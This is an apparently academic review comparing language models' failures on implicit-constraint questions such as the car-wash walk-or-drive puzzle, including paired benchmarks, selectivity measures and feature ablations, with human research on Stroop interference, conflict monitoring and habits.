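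Two of Perplexity's models correctly chose driving, but their answers were no more reassuring. They reasoned that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, one of the two made the same argument every time but concluded that the user should walk.

The car wash question has also become too famous to be a good test. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes researcher Marina Danilevsky as saying that models have now learned it from the internet. If so, "drive" may have become the default answer to any similar question.

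### Why a correct "drive" is ambiguous

A model that answers "drive" may have taken into account that the car must be at the car wash, or it may tend to answer "drive" regardless. To tell these apart, we need a second question in which the constraint no longer applies. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs a car-wash question with one about picking up a gift card from the car wash, where walking is the better answer. If a model answers "drive" to both, its answers don't show that it takes the constraint into account.

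Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the action the constraint requires (here, driving) when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action when the constraint has been removed. *Selectivity* is the difference between them, and paired accuracy is the average accuracy on the two kinds of question:

$$\text{selectivity} = p_A - p_R \qquad \text{paired accuracy} = \frac{p_A + (1 - p_R)}{2}$$

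In the revised version of the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the required action every time the constraint applied ($p_A$ = 1.00) and 18 percent of the time when it did not ($p_R$ = 0.18). Its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and its paired accuracy is (1.00 + 0.82) ÷ 2 = 0.91. A model that always chose driving would get every car-wash question right, but its selectivity would be 0 and its paired accuracy would be 0.50, the same as random guessing.

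These measures weight both errors equally, although one may be worse. Driving to collect a gift card wastes a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty. If it is unclear whether the constraint applies, driving may be the sensible choice. Low selectivity means that the answer depends little on the constraint, which is not always a sign of bad advice.

### What the revised paper changed

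The first version of the paper, from March 2026, introduced the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 questions. Some have an unstated constraint that conflicts with a tempting cue such as a short distance or a low price, and others have the constraint removed. Li and colleagues tested 14 models and reported that none got more than 75 percent of the questions right in all ten runs. They have since withdrawn or softened several of their claims.

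| March version | Revised version |
|---|---|
| No model exceeds 75%. | This score mixes questions with and without a constraint, so it does not measure overrides. With a constraint, models were right in 71–94% of runs. |
| Distance affects the answer 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal does. | The ratio ranges from 0.5 to 38, depending on the model and on how the phrases are replaced. It gives only a rough ranking. |
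| Stronger cues do not reliably lower accuracy. | In 19 matched scenarios, accuracy was 70% with strong cues, 76% with medium ones and 84% with weak ones. |
| Cues about saving time, or about a shop's name, show the same kind of failure as distance. | These tests had no usable comparison or had debatable answers. |

The correction about cue strength matters for the comparison with people. In March, Li and colleagues took the lack of a clear trend as a sign that models failed to retrieve the constraint, rather than that two responses competed. We would expect the new trend if responses competed, since a stronger cue should interfere more. But the evidence is not clean, because one of the weak cues puts the car wash two miles away, where many people would drive even without a car to wash.

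The paired questions also had a flaw, which was that they differed in more than the constraint. The gift-card question has a different goal from the car-wash question and much of its wording is different, and other pairs had similar differences. The two questions in a pair also differed in length by 10 words on average. In March, 12 of the 14 models did worse when the constraint was removed, which suggested that they favoured the cautious option, but they may have been responding to any of these other differences.

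### Missed constraints and over-applied constraints

Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 more closely matched pairs. The two questions in each pair share the same goal and the same two options, and their lengths differ by at most two words. A single edit determines whether the constraint applies. Twenty trained raters judged the questions, and none saw both versions of a scenario in the same round. A scenario qualified only if at least four out of five raters chose the required action in one version and the alternative in the other.

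Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026. The last two columns count scenarios by the model's most common answers. "Missed" means that the model ignored the constraint in both versions, and "over-applied" means that it chose the required action in both.

| | Required action, constraint present | Same action, constraint removed | Selectivity | Missed | Over-applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
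| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0 | 19 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 1 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 6 | 23 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 10 | 26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 14 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 8 | 29 |
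| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 19 | 39 |
| Human raters | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.87 | – | – |

The ten models together over-applied a constraint 216 times and missed one only 62 times. A test with only the questions that contain a constraint would have detected none of the over-applications. It would also have ranked the models differently. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on those questions but fourth in selectivity, and GPT-5.4 ranks above GPT-OSS-120B on those questions but below it in selectivity.

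The best model was about as selective as the human raters, but the comparison favors the raters because their own answers determined which scenarios were kept. Even with that advantage, the raters chose the required action about 10 percent of the time when the constraint requiring it was absent.

The models mostly missed constraints of the car-wash kind, in which an object has to be present. On the 16 scenarios of this kind, they chose the required action 73 percent of the time, compared with at least 92 percent for each of the other four kinds. GPT-5.4 chose it 47 percent of the time on these scenarios and 100 percent of the time on all the others. The car-wash question is unusually hard, so it is a poor guide to how often models miss other everyday constraints.

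Many of the misses may not be overrides. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the constraint, accuracy rose from 80 to 97 percent in Llama 4 Scout and from 87 to 98 percent in GPT-OSS-120B. A neutral clause of similar length made almost no difference. Both models could use the constraint once it was stated, so they had probably often failed to infer it. They may also have inferred it too weakly to change the answer, until the added clause strengthened it.

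### Does the constraint decide the answer or only shift it?

If a model understands that the car has to be at the car wash, the distance shouldn't matter. Li and colleagues tested this by varying the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance they measured the log-probability of "walk" minus that of "drive", so a positive score means the model favours walking. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where the answer should depend on the distance.

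In all seven models tested, the scores for the car wash fell with distance, much as they did for the coffee shop, and the correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. If the constraint had fully determined the decision, the car-wash curve would have been flat and below zero. The car-wash curve was 2 to 10 units lower than the coffee-shop curve on average, so the constraint seems to have shifted the preference towards driving without removing the influence of distance.

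Context can greatly shift a model's preference without changing its answer. At 10 metres, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 for the coffee shop and 12.8 for the car wash. The difference of 13.9 means the odds of walking were about a million times lower for the car wash. But "walk" was still about 360,000 times as probable as "drive", and the model only began to favour driving at 1 km, compared with 10 km for the coffee shop.

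In March, Li and colleagues concluded that the goal "weakly modulates but never gates the decision". This might seem to separate models from people, who can follow a rule whatever the distance. However, the leading theory of the Stroop task also explains control as a shift. In the 1990 network, the instruction to name the colour adds 4 to the total input of each unit in the colour pathway. If a unit's activation is $a$ and its total input is $x$, then

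$$\log \frac{a}{1-a} = x$$

On this logarithmic scale, the instruction moves the unit up by exactly 4, and the ink colour has the same effect as before. That shift is enough for the network to name the colour correctly.

Whether the instruction counts as a shift or a gate depends on the scale. The ink raises its unit's activation more than three times as much with the instruction as without it, so on the activation scale the instruction looks like a gate that lets more colour information through. Similarly, a model could choose driving more than 99 percent of the time at every distance and still have a sloping curve in log-probabilities.

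A shift alone therefore doesn't show that models work differently from people. The answer depends on whether the shift is large enough. GPT-OSS-120B had a sloping curve too, but it favoured walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away and driving to a car wash at the same distance. It preferred driving in all six wordings of the original question. In another test, a cheaper shop couldn't provide the service the customer needed. The price affected the scores, but five of six models favoured the right shop at every price.

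A better comparison would give people the same range of distances, with a time limit, and record both their choices and their response times. If people took longer to decide about a car wash 50 metres away than about one 5 km away, their response times would resemble the models' curves even if they always chose driving.

Li and colleagues scored the models' answers without letting them write anything first, so the curves don't show what the models would advise after thinking. In these scores, GPT-OSS-20B even preferred walking to a coffee shop 100 km away. The coffee-shop question also has a different destination and different wording, so the constraint may not account for the whole shift.

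### Prompts that seem to help

The simplest remedy is to tell the model how to reason. Jo did this with STAR, a job-interview format in which the model describes the situation, task, action and result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered the car-wash question correctly in 17 of 20 runs with this format, compared with none of 20 without it. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 correct runs, and as getting the person there in the three failures. This suggests that the format helped the model notice the constraint. But Jo didn't include a question without the constraint, so we can't tell whether the format also made the model recommend driving when walking would do.

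The gain may also be fragile. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with the STAR format alone, but in only 0 to 6 of 20 runs when the same format was part of a longer prompt from a working product.

Li and colleagues' test of their own remedy shows why paired questions are needed. In March they reported that asking models to list the necessary conditions before answering improved two of the three models tested. In the revised paper they split such results by type of question. GPT-5.4 improved both with and without the constraint. Llama 4 Scout improved by 30 points on questions without the constraint but got 10 points worse on questions with it, so the prompt had worsened the original problem in a way the overall score didn't show.

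Three prompts, tested on CORE-100 with four models, asked the model to think step by step, list the necessary conditions, or break the goal into steps and resources. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations reliably improved selectivity after correction for the number of tests. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break the goal down raised its selectivity by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 was 31 percentage points more likely to choose the action a hidden constraint would require in questions where no such constraint applied.

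These results cover one wording of each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6 had no room to improve on the questions with a constraint. Remedies that don't rely on prompts may work better.

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) reported an earlier experiment in which asking the same four models to think step by step lowered their accuracy by 40 to 64 points when the constraint was absent. But on CORE-100, the same instruction changed their accuracy on such questions by little more than one point.

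The grading may explain much of this difference. In the earlier experiment, a single language model judged all the answers. When Li and colleagues tested a different judge on CORE-100, they gave it a description of the constraint even for questions where they had removed the constraint. The judge marked 95 of 96 correct answers to those questions as wrong. With neutral instructions, it made no such mistakes. If the earlier judge was misled in the same way, the prompts did far less harm than it seemed. The earlier experiment also used less closely matched pairs, which could explain some of the difference.

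### Benchmarks that ask each question once

Other benchmarks score such questions individually. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions in 20 categories. One category has questions like the car-wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to a nearby dock to have a boat repaired. The models averaged 40 percent on it, tied for the lowest average of any category. GPT-4o scored zero and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73 percent.

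A model that always chose to bring the boat or the car would do very well on these questions, and BrainBench has no matching questions where leaving the vehicle behind is the right answer. The low scores are still informative, because a general preference for the cautious option can't explain why a model leaves the boat behind. Single questions can therefore show that a model misses constraints, but not that a high-scoring model recognises when one applies.

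The category also has only five questions, and the published totals imply three answers to each, although Tang describes ten runs. Turning on thinking lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score in this category by 6.7 points, or one answer out of 15. Tang calls the questions trivially easy for people but didn't test any people. In Wunderlich's survey, more than a quarter of people got the car-wash question wrong.

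*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger set of 1,145 requests that cannot work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded them with distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, avoided the trap 54.8 percent of the time. Wu and colleagues selected requests that had fooled a model, so this result is a poor guide to how often such failures happen in everyday use.

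Wu and colleagues' results provide better evidence of overrides than a wrong answer alone. Depending on the model, 13 to 44 percent of responses identified the problem but complied with the request anyway. When they took such cases from four models and asked about the underlying fact without the original task, the models answered correctly more than 90 percent of the time.

Telling a model to check whether a task is feasible also made it avoid many more traps. But every request in the set was impossible, so the test couldn't show whether the instruction would also make the model object to feasible requests.

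## Conflict monitoring and adjustment after conflict

Cohen and colleagues set the task-demand signal in the 1990 network themselves. People seem to adjust their own control as they go, since they show more Stroop interference on the first one or two items of a block than on later ones. In *Conflict Monitoring and Cognitive Control*, Botvinick, Braver and colleagues (2001) proposed that the brain measures how strongly incompatible responses are competing and raises control when competition is high. Earlier theories had given this job to a kind of inner supervisor, without explaining how it knew when to step in.

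### A formula for conflict

Botvinick and colleagues define conflict as the simultaneous activation of responses that exclude each other. To measure it, they borrowed a formula for the "energy" of a neural network:

$$E = -\sum_{i<j} a_i a_j w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations of two response units, and $w_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection between them, which is negative because competing responses inhibit each other. If that strength is −1, the conflict between two responses is the product of their activations.

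If the response "red" has an activation of 0.9 and "green" has 0.1, the conflict is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If the activations are 0.6 and 0.5, the conflict is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, more than three times as much. Conflict is zero when only one response is active, however strongly. It is also low when both are weak, since activations of 0.2 and 0.2 give 0.04.

We can do a similar calculation with a language model's probabilities. In the invented story that moves the capital of France, "Lyon" had a probability of 0.60 and "Paris" 0.30, so their product is 0.18. When the story kept the capital in Paris, "Paris" had a probability of 0.98, so its product with any other answer is below 0.02. But being able to calculate a model's conflict from outside doesn't mean that the model calculates it. A monitor in Botvinick's sense has to measure the conflict and use the result to change what happens next.

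### From conflict to control

In the theory, the conflict on one trial changes the strength of control on the next:

$$C_{t+1} = \lambda C_t + (1-\lambda)(\alpha E_t + \beta)$$

$C_t$ is the strength of control on trial $t$, and $E_t$ is the conflict on that trial. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ convert conflict into units of control. The constant $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines how much control carries over from one trial to the next.

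Botvinick and colleagues first applied the rule to a network that performs the flanker task. Control in this network is the amount of input to a unit that favours the middle letter. The total input is fixed at 3, and the positions on either side share the rest. They used $\lambda$ = 0.5, $\alpha$ = 4.41 and $\beta$ = 1.08. The table shows what happens if control starts at 2, using invented conflict values.

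| | After a congruent trial | After an incongruent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict on that trial | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Next input to the middle position | 1.76 | 2.20 |
| Next input to each side | 0.62 | 0.40 |

After the incongruent trial, the network gives more weight to the middle letter and less to the flankers. It therefore responds faster if the next row is incongruent. If the next row is congruent, it responds more slowly because the flankers contribute less to the correct response.

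A larger $\lambda$ makes control change more gradually. For a simulation of the Stroop task, Botvinick and colleagues set it to 0.95, so the latest trial had a weight of only 0.05 and control depended on the mix of items over many trials. In a third simulation, conflict made the network respond more cautiously, which reproduced the way people slow down and become more accurate after a mistake. The same rule covers three different effects, but each simulation used different constants and a different meaning of "control". Although the general pattern of results didn't depend on the exact constants, this flexibility makes the successful simulations weaker evidence.

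### The anterior cingulate cortex

Botvinick and colleagues suggested that the monitor is in the *anterior cingulate cortex* (ACC), a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Brain scans had shown more activity there on incongruent Stroop items than on congruent or neutral ones. That result alone could mean that the ACC exerts control rather than measuring conflict.

If the ACC exerts control, it should be very active when an incongruent item arrives while control is already strong. If it measures conflict, it should be less active then, because strong control leaves less conflict to measure. In two scanning experiments by members of the same group, the ACC responded more to incongruent items when control was probably weak, because incongruent items were rare in one experiment and because the previous item had been congruent in the other.

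Carter, Braver and colleagues (1998), in *Anterior Cingulate Cortex, Error Detection, and the Online Monitoring of Performance*, examined whether the ACC responds only to mistakes. People watched a series of letters and pressed one key for an X that came right after an A and another key for anything else. Because 70 percent of trials were an A followed by an X, people were inclined to press the first key whenever they saw either letter. The same part of the ACC became more active both when they made errors and when they correctly resisted this inclination.

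The theory also requires a link between the ACC and later behaviour. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control* (2004), Kerns, Cohen and colleagues found that conflict-related activity in the ACC predicted subsequent adjustments in a Stroop task, but this is still a correlation. Botvinick and colleagues had proposed stimulating the cells that respond to conflict as a stronger test. If the theory is right, this should reduce flanker interference even though the task has produced no extra conflict.

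People also take longer to answer incongruent items, so a brain signal that seems to reflect conflict may partly reflect the time spent on the item. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* reports that congruency and response time affected brain signals at largely the same moments. We would expect this overlap if the signals reflect conflict, but it makes the two explanations hard to separate.

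### Conflict just after a mistake

The theory also offers an explanation of the *error-related negativity* (ERN), the electrical signal that follows a mistake. In fast tasks, people often respond before they have finished processing the stimulus. Processing continues, so the right response becomes active while the wrong one is still under way, and conflict peaks just after the mistake. On correct incongruent trials, conflict peaks before the response.

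Gehring and Fencsik tested this in 1999 by recording muscle activity in both hands during a flanker task. When people corrected an error, the wrong and right movements typically overlapped, and the ERN coincided with the overlap. Yeung, Botvinick and Cohen (2004) note that people often make such corrections immediately, even when told not to. In another experiment, people had to wait two seconds before responding, and their errors produced no ERN, presumably because the competition was over by then.

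Other researchers think the ERN reflects error detection, or how much the error matters to the person. The ERN does grow when money is at stake or the instructions stress accuracy. This doesn't rule out the conflict theory, because people who pay closer attention to the target may activate the right response more strongly after a mistake.

### Smaller interference after an incongruent item

The best-known behavioural evidence for the theory predates it. Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992), in *Optimizing the Use of Information*, found that flankers interfered less after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. This is called *conflict adaptation*, the Gratton effect or the congruency sequence effect. Gratton and colleagues proposed that people rely more on the flankers when they expect them to be useful. Researchers have since found the effect many times in various conflict tasks, according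 to the review *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*. In the Simon task, interference sometimes reverses after an incongruent trial.

Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, provide a clear example. Sixteen people saw a row of five arrows for about an eighth of a second, then a single arrow, and had to press a key for the direction of the single one. These are their mean response times:

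| Previous trial | Congruent trial | Incongruent trial | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 414 ms | 498 ms | 84 ms |
| Incongruent | 428 ms | 492 ms | 64 ms |

Interference was 20 ms smaller after an incongruent trial, with 6 ms coming from faster responses to incongruent items and 14 ms from slower responses to congruent ones. This fits the theory, because people who attend less to the distracting arrows also benefit less from them when they are congruent.

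People also show less interference when incongruent items are common. In a 1992 Stroop experiment by Tzelgov and colleagues, incongruent items made up 12.5, 25 or 37.5 percent of a block, congruent items made up the same share, and the rest were neutral. As incongruent items became more common, interference relative to neutral items fell, while facilitation hardly changed. Botvinick and colleagues reproduced this pattern with their slowly changing version of the rule.

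### Explanations based on memory

Conflict adaptation can also arise from memory for the previous display. In 2003, Mayr and colleagues pointed out a flaw in flanker tasks that use only left and right arrows. When two congruent or two incongruent displays follow each other, either everything repeats or everything changes. When one kind follows the other, either the middle arrow or the flankers repeat, but never both. Lee, Verhaeghen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta-analytic evidence for the complex mechanisms underlying congruency sequence effect* that a partial repetition can slow people down because the repeated part brings back the memory of what accompanied it in the previous display. These partial repetitions occur on exactly the trials that should be slower according to the conflict theory.

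Adding more colours or arrows lets researchers leave out trials with repetitions, but it can create another problem. In a Stroop task with four colours where half the items are congruent, the word "red" appears in red ink half the time and in each of the other inks only a sixth of the time. People can learn that "red" most often goes with the answer "red", which speeds up congruent items. This benefit tends to be larger after another frequent pairing, so it looks like conflict adaptation. Schmidt and De Houwer (2011) argued that repetitions and learned pairings of this kind are the main cause of the Gratton effect.

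Evidence from the proportion of incongruent items has a related problem. Jacoby and colleagues reported in 2003 that interference depends on the history of each word. Half the items in their list were congruent, but some words appeared mostly in congruent items and others mostly in incongruent ones. The mostly congruent words interfered more. People can't have produced this difference by adjusting their general attention in advance, because they didn't know which word would come next.

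Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007) showed in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* that the original conflict model cannot produce this result. They compared that model with a version in which conflict changes attention only to the particular colour on that trial. The table shows the difference in network processing cycles between incongruent and congruent items.

| What conflict adjusts | Mostly congruent words | Mostly incongruent words |
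|---|---|---|
| Attention to all colours | 164.2 | 163.5 |
| Attention to one colour | 191.5 | 161.3 |

The second version also reproduced the effect of making incongruent items more common in the whole list about as well as the original did. The list effect is therefore weaker evidence for general control than it first appeared. But the second version loses all conflict adaptation when stimuli don't repeat, whereas in people the effect usually shrinks but remains. Blais and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of control.

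Learned pairings could explain the item effect without any control. In the simulated lists, the word "blue" appeared in red ink on 27 of 36 trials, so a person could often guess the answer "red" from the word. In *The relative attractiveness of distractors and targets affects the coming and going*, Bugg (2014) found that the cause depends on the display. When the display drew attention to the distractors, learned pairings caused the effect, but letter and arrow versions of the flanker task gave different kinds of results.

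### What remains in better experiments

Schmidt and Weissman designed their experiment to remove both problems. They alternated between left-right arrows and up-down arrows, so nothing could repeat from one trial to the next. Each distracting arrow appeared equally often with a matching target and an opposite one, so it didn't predict the answer. The 20 ms reduction in interference therefore can't come from immediate repetitions or unequal pairings.

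Several earlier experiments with this kind of design, including a flanker task and a Stroop task, had found no conflict adaptation. One experiment found it when all responses used the same hand but not when they used both hands. Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014), in *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, did find it in a flanker task and two Stroop tasks that controlled for repetitions and learned pairings.

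Lee and colleagues combined the results of 311 experiments, expressing each effect as a multiple of its typical variation between people. The average effect was 1.28 in experiments that included repetitions and was still large, at 0.95, in those that minimised both problems. One statistical check suggested that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished, but another showed no sign of missing studies.

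In experiments that mixed two tasks, the average size of the effect was 1.54 when both trials came from the same task and 0.27 when they came from different ones. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single monitor that raises a person's general level of control.

These experiments make it unlikely that memory for repeated features and pairings fully explains the adjustment. They don't prove that conflict triggers it, because expectation could still do so. Egner (2014), in *Creatures of habit (and control)*, argues that the choice between control and memory is misleading. On this view, people learn several things at once on each trial, ranging from specific pairings of stimulus and response to more abstract settings of attention.

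### How much control is worth applying

A measure of conflict can indicate that a task needs more control, but it doesn't settle whether the extra effort is worthwhile. In 2013, Amitai Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen proposed that the ACC weighs the benefits of control against its cost. For each possible control signal $s$, the expected value is

$$\text{EVC}(s) = \sum_i P(\text{outcome}_i \mid s, \text{situation}) \times \text{value}(\text{outcome}_i) - \text{cost}(s)$$

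The brain would then choose the signal with the highest value. Suppose concentrating harder raises the chance of a right answer from 80 to 95 percent, and the effort counts as a loss of 1 point. Concentrating is worthwhile if a right answer earns 10 points, because it gains 1.5 points on average, but not if a right answer earns 5 points, because it then gains only 0.75.

Conflict still matters in this account, as one of several signs that more control would be worthwhile. The account can also explain why people stop trying on a difficult task with a small reward, even though conflict remains high. But it is harder to test, because researchers can't directly observe how burdensome people find mental effort.

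### Two coloured words in one image

Some researchers use conflict to catch errors in language models or build controllers that respond to it, but a model might also adjust to conflict on its own. In *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, Xiaoyang Hu showed 13 models images of two coloured words and asked for the two ink colours in order. Each word could be congruent or incongruent. The two words had no colour in common, in ink or in meaning, which rules out repetition as an explanation. The models also couldn't have learned any pairings, since their weights were fixed and each prompt contained only one image.

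12 of the 13 models gave the ink colour of an incongruent second word a higher log-probability when the first word was also incongruent. The exception was Qwen2.5 VL 72B, which named every colour correctly. Hu suspects that the task was too easy for the model to show the effect. That is possible, but a smaller model from the same family also had a perfect score and still showed the effect.

Hu's test of conflict adaptation compares only incongruent second words, so a model that did better on every kind of second word after an incongruent first word would pass without any reduction in interference. In Schmidt and Weissman's experiment, most of the effect came from the congruent items, which Hu's test leaves out.

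The biggest difficulty is that the first word may clarify the task. If the word "green" appears in red ink and the model answers "red", its answer shows that it is naming inks, whereas the same answer to the word "red" in red ink would fit reading just as well. An incongruent first word and its answer may therefore act like a clearer instruction for the second word, with no need for a conflict monitor.

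Hu acknowledges this possibility. The prompt told the models not to read the words, which should have left little doubt about the task. But prompt wording made a large difference in Teker and colleagues' tests, so a further reminder could still help.

### Removing features from the model

Hu then looked for signs of conflict inside one of the models, InternVL 3.5 4B, using a *transcoder*, a tool that describes a layer's processing as a combination of many features, only a few of which are normally active at once. The transcoder came from the language model on which InternVL is based, so the match is imperfect. Hu compared images whose first word was incongruent with images whose first word was congruent, keeping the second word incongruent in both, and grouped features that tended to be active together.

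One group, in layers 24 and 25, was more active after an incongruent first word. To find out what it contributed, Hu set its features to zero and repeated the test. These are the error rates on incongruent second words:

| First word | Features intact | Features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

Errors on congruent second words hardly changed, so the model needs these features mainly when the word and ink color don't match. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation between the features and conflict would be.

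But the features don't seem to be responsible for most of the adaptation, because an incongruent first word still helped after Hu removed them. Its advantage even grew, from 15 to 38 percentage points. Percentage points can be misleading when error rates are this different, so we can also compare the odds of an error. With the features intact, the odds were 8.3 times as high after a congruent first word as after an incongruent one, and without them they were still 5.5 times as high.

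The features may do something quite general. They are active in many contexts and have no clear interpretation, unlike the features Hu found for individual colours and words. With these general features removed, the model sometimes repeated the word "ink" instead of naming the second colour, which it had never done before. This error is not the prepotent response, so removing the features may have disrupted more than the handling of conflict.

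An earlier abstract of *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* called the group "causally necessary for conflict resolution", but the later version describes it more cautiously as "conflict-modulated". A feature that changes with conflict doesn't necessarily measure it. For example, an image with two incongruent words involves four colours, while an image with one congruent and one incongruent word involves three, so a feature that responded to the number of colours would show the same difference. Hu's results are good evidence that the first word affects how models handle the second, but they give little reason to think that the models monitor conflict.

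### How to test for a monitor

A neutral first item, such as a row of Xs in red ink, could separate monitoring from clarification. The answer "red" can only refer to the ink, so it clarifies the task, but the Xs cause little conflict. If clarification explains Hu's result, the Xs should help the model with the second item about as much as an incongruent word does. If monitoring explains it, they should help no more than a congruent word does. An incongruent word might still clarify the task slightly better, because it shows what to do when word and ink disagree. Researchers could reduce that difference by starting every prompt with several solved incongruent examples.

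The first item could also come from a different task, such as a row of arrows, which would give no information about whether to name inks. A clear benefit would be strong evidence for monitoring, but the lack of one would be only weak evidence against it, since even people barely adjust from one task to another.

A test of the internal features would have to show that they track the amount of conflict and change later behaviour. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports evidence of this kind for a different signal, a model's internal confidence. This signal contains information that the answer's probability does not, and intervening on it affects whether the model detects its errors.

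To test for a conflict signal, researchers could first check whether a feature's activation rises with the product of the two competing answers' probabilities, in both flanker and Stroop tasks. They could then raise the activation artificially while the model processes a congruent first word, but not while it processes the second. This would be the counterpart of stimulating conflict cells in the ACC. If interference on the second word fell, the feature would be acting as Botvinick and colleagues expect a monitor to act, because the first word would have provided no real conflict or clearer instruction to explain the drop.

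## Habit, goals and time to deliberate

Research on habits is about what drives an action, whereas conflict monitoring is about how much control a person applies. An action is *goal-directed* if the person performs it for an outcome they currently want, and *habitual* if a cue triggers it regardless of what they want. Someone who drives towards the office on a day off is acting out of habit, because getting there is no use to them that day.

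A language model might give a familiar wrong answer because the question triggers it directly, or because the model works towards an answer and goes wrong on the way. If the question triggers it, time to deliberate should help. That is roughly what happens in people, but models that think before answering sometimes do worse.

### Making the outcome worthless

Habitual and goal-directed actions look the same as long as the outcome is worth having. In the early twentieth century, Edward Thorndike held that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response. Edward Tolman held that animals learn what their actions produce. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that the two theories predict different behavior when the outcome changes. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food should press less once it no longer wants the food or pressing no longer produces it. A rat that presses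 because the sight of the lever triggers the movement should keep pressing.

Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson turned this idea into a test called *outcome devaluation*, described in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018). Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food pellets. They then make the pellets unattractive, away from the lever, by letting the rats eat a large amount or by making them ill after eating. Finally, they return the rats to the lever and count the presses without delivering any food. They withhold the food because a rat that pressed and received disgusting pellets could learn to stop from that experience alone.

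After moderate training, rats press a lever less for food they no longer want than for food they still want, so they must be taking the outcome into account. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the food they no longer want.

### Two controllers

Why would an animal have two ways of choosing an action? Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, answer with two controllers that estimate the value of an action differently. The goal-directed one uses *tree search*, which means that it works through the likely consequences of each action, step by step. For a lever that produces food, the calculation is roughly

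$$V(\text{press}) = P(\text{food} \mid \text{press}) \times V(\text{food})$$

Suppose a rat gets food nine times out of ten when it presses a lever, and the food has a value of 1. Pressing then has a value of 0.9. If the rat eats its fill and the value of food drops to 0, the value of pressing also drops to 0, before the rat touches the lever again.

The habitual controller uses *caching*. It stores the 0.9 and keeps no record of what the lever produces, so the number changes only when the rat presses again and experiences the result. This makes caching quick and easy but slow to adapt.

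Daw and colleagues suggest that the brain relies on whichever controller has the less uncertain estimates. Early in training this is tree search, which makes better use of limited experience because each new observation immediately changes the estimates for all the steps leading up to it. Caching passes that information back one step at a time. With more training, control shifts to caching because the cached values become reliable, while tree search still adds a little error at every step it calculates.

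The theory also predicts when long training should not create a habit. Entering the food tray is only one step away from eating, so the search is short and stays accurate. Rats' tray entries remained sensitive to devaluation after extensive training, although the difference was reliable only when researchers combined several groups of rats. Rats that had learned two actions for two different foods also stayed goal-directed. According to the theory, this is because their experience is spread over more possibilities, which reduces the accuracy of caching more than that of search.

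Brain damage provides evidence that the controllers are separate. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, remain goal-directed even after extensive training. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats insensitive to devaluation after only moderate training.

Practice strengthens a pathway in the 1990 Stroop network, but in this account it makes an estimate more trustworthy, and the habit takes over because it is usually right.

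### Habits are hard to produce in people

If the same theory applies to people, longer training should make them less sensitive to devaluation. When de Wit and colleagues wrote, only one experiment had shown this. Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, then let each person eat one of the snacks until they wanted no more of it. People trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than people trained for one day.

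De Wit and colleagues tried five times to find the same effect and failed each time.

| Outcome | How it lost its value | Amounts of training compared |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a shock | Researchers disconnected the electrode | 2 and 33 trials per cue |
| Avoiding a loud noise | Researchers removed the earpiece | 4, 48 and 96 trials per cue |
| Winning coins | Some coins now cost points | 32 and 160 trials per cue |
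| Snacks (two experiments) | People ate one snack until full | 1 and 3 days |

In the shock experiment, people's responses to the cue for the disconnected shock fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the cue whose shock still seemed possible. Responses to the cue for the removed noise fell by 79 points. People were responding to avoid the shock or noise, and longer training didn't reliably change that.

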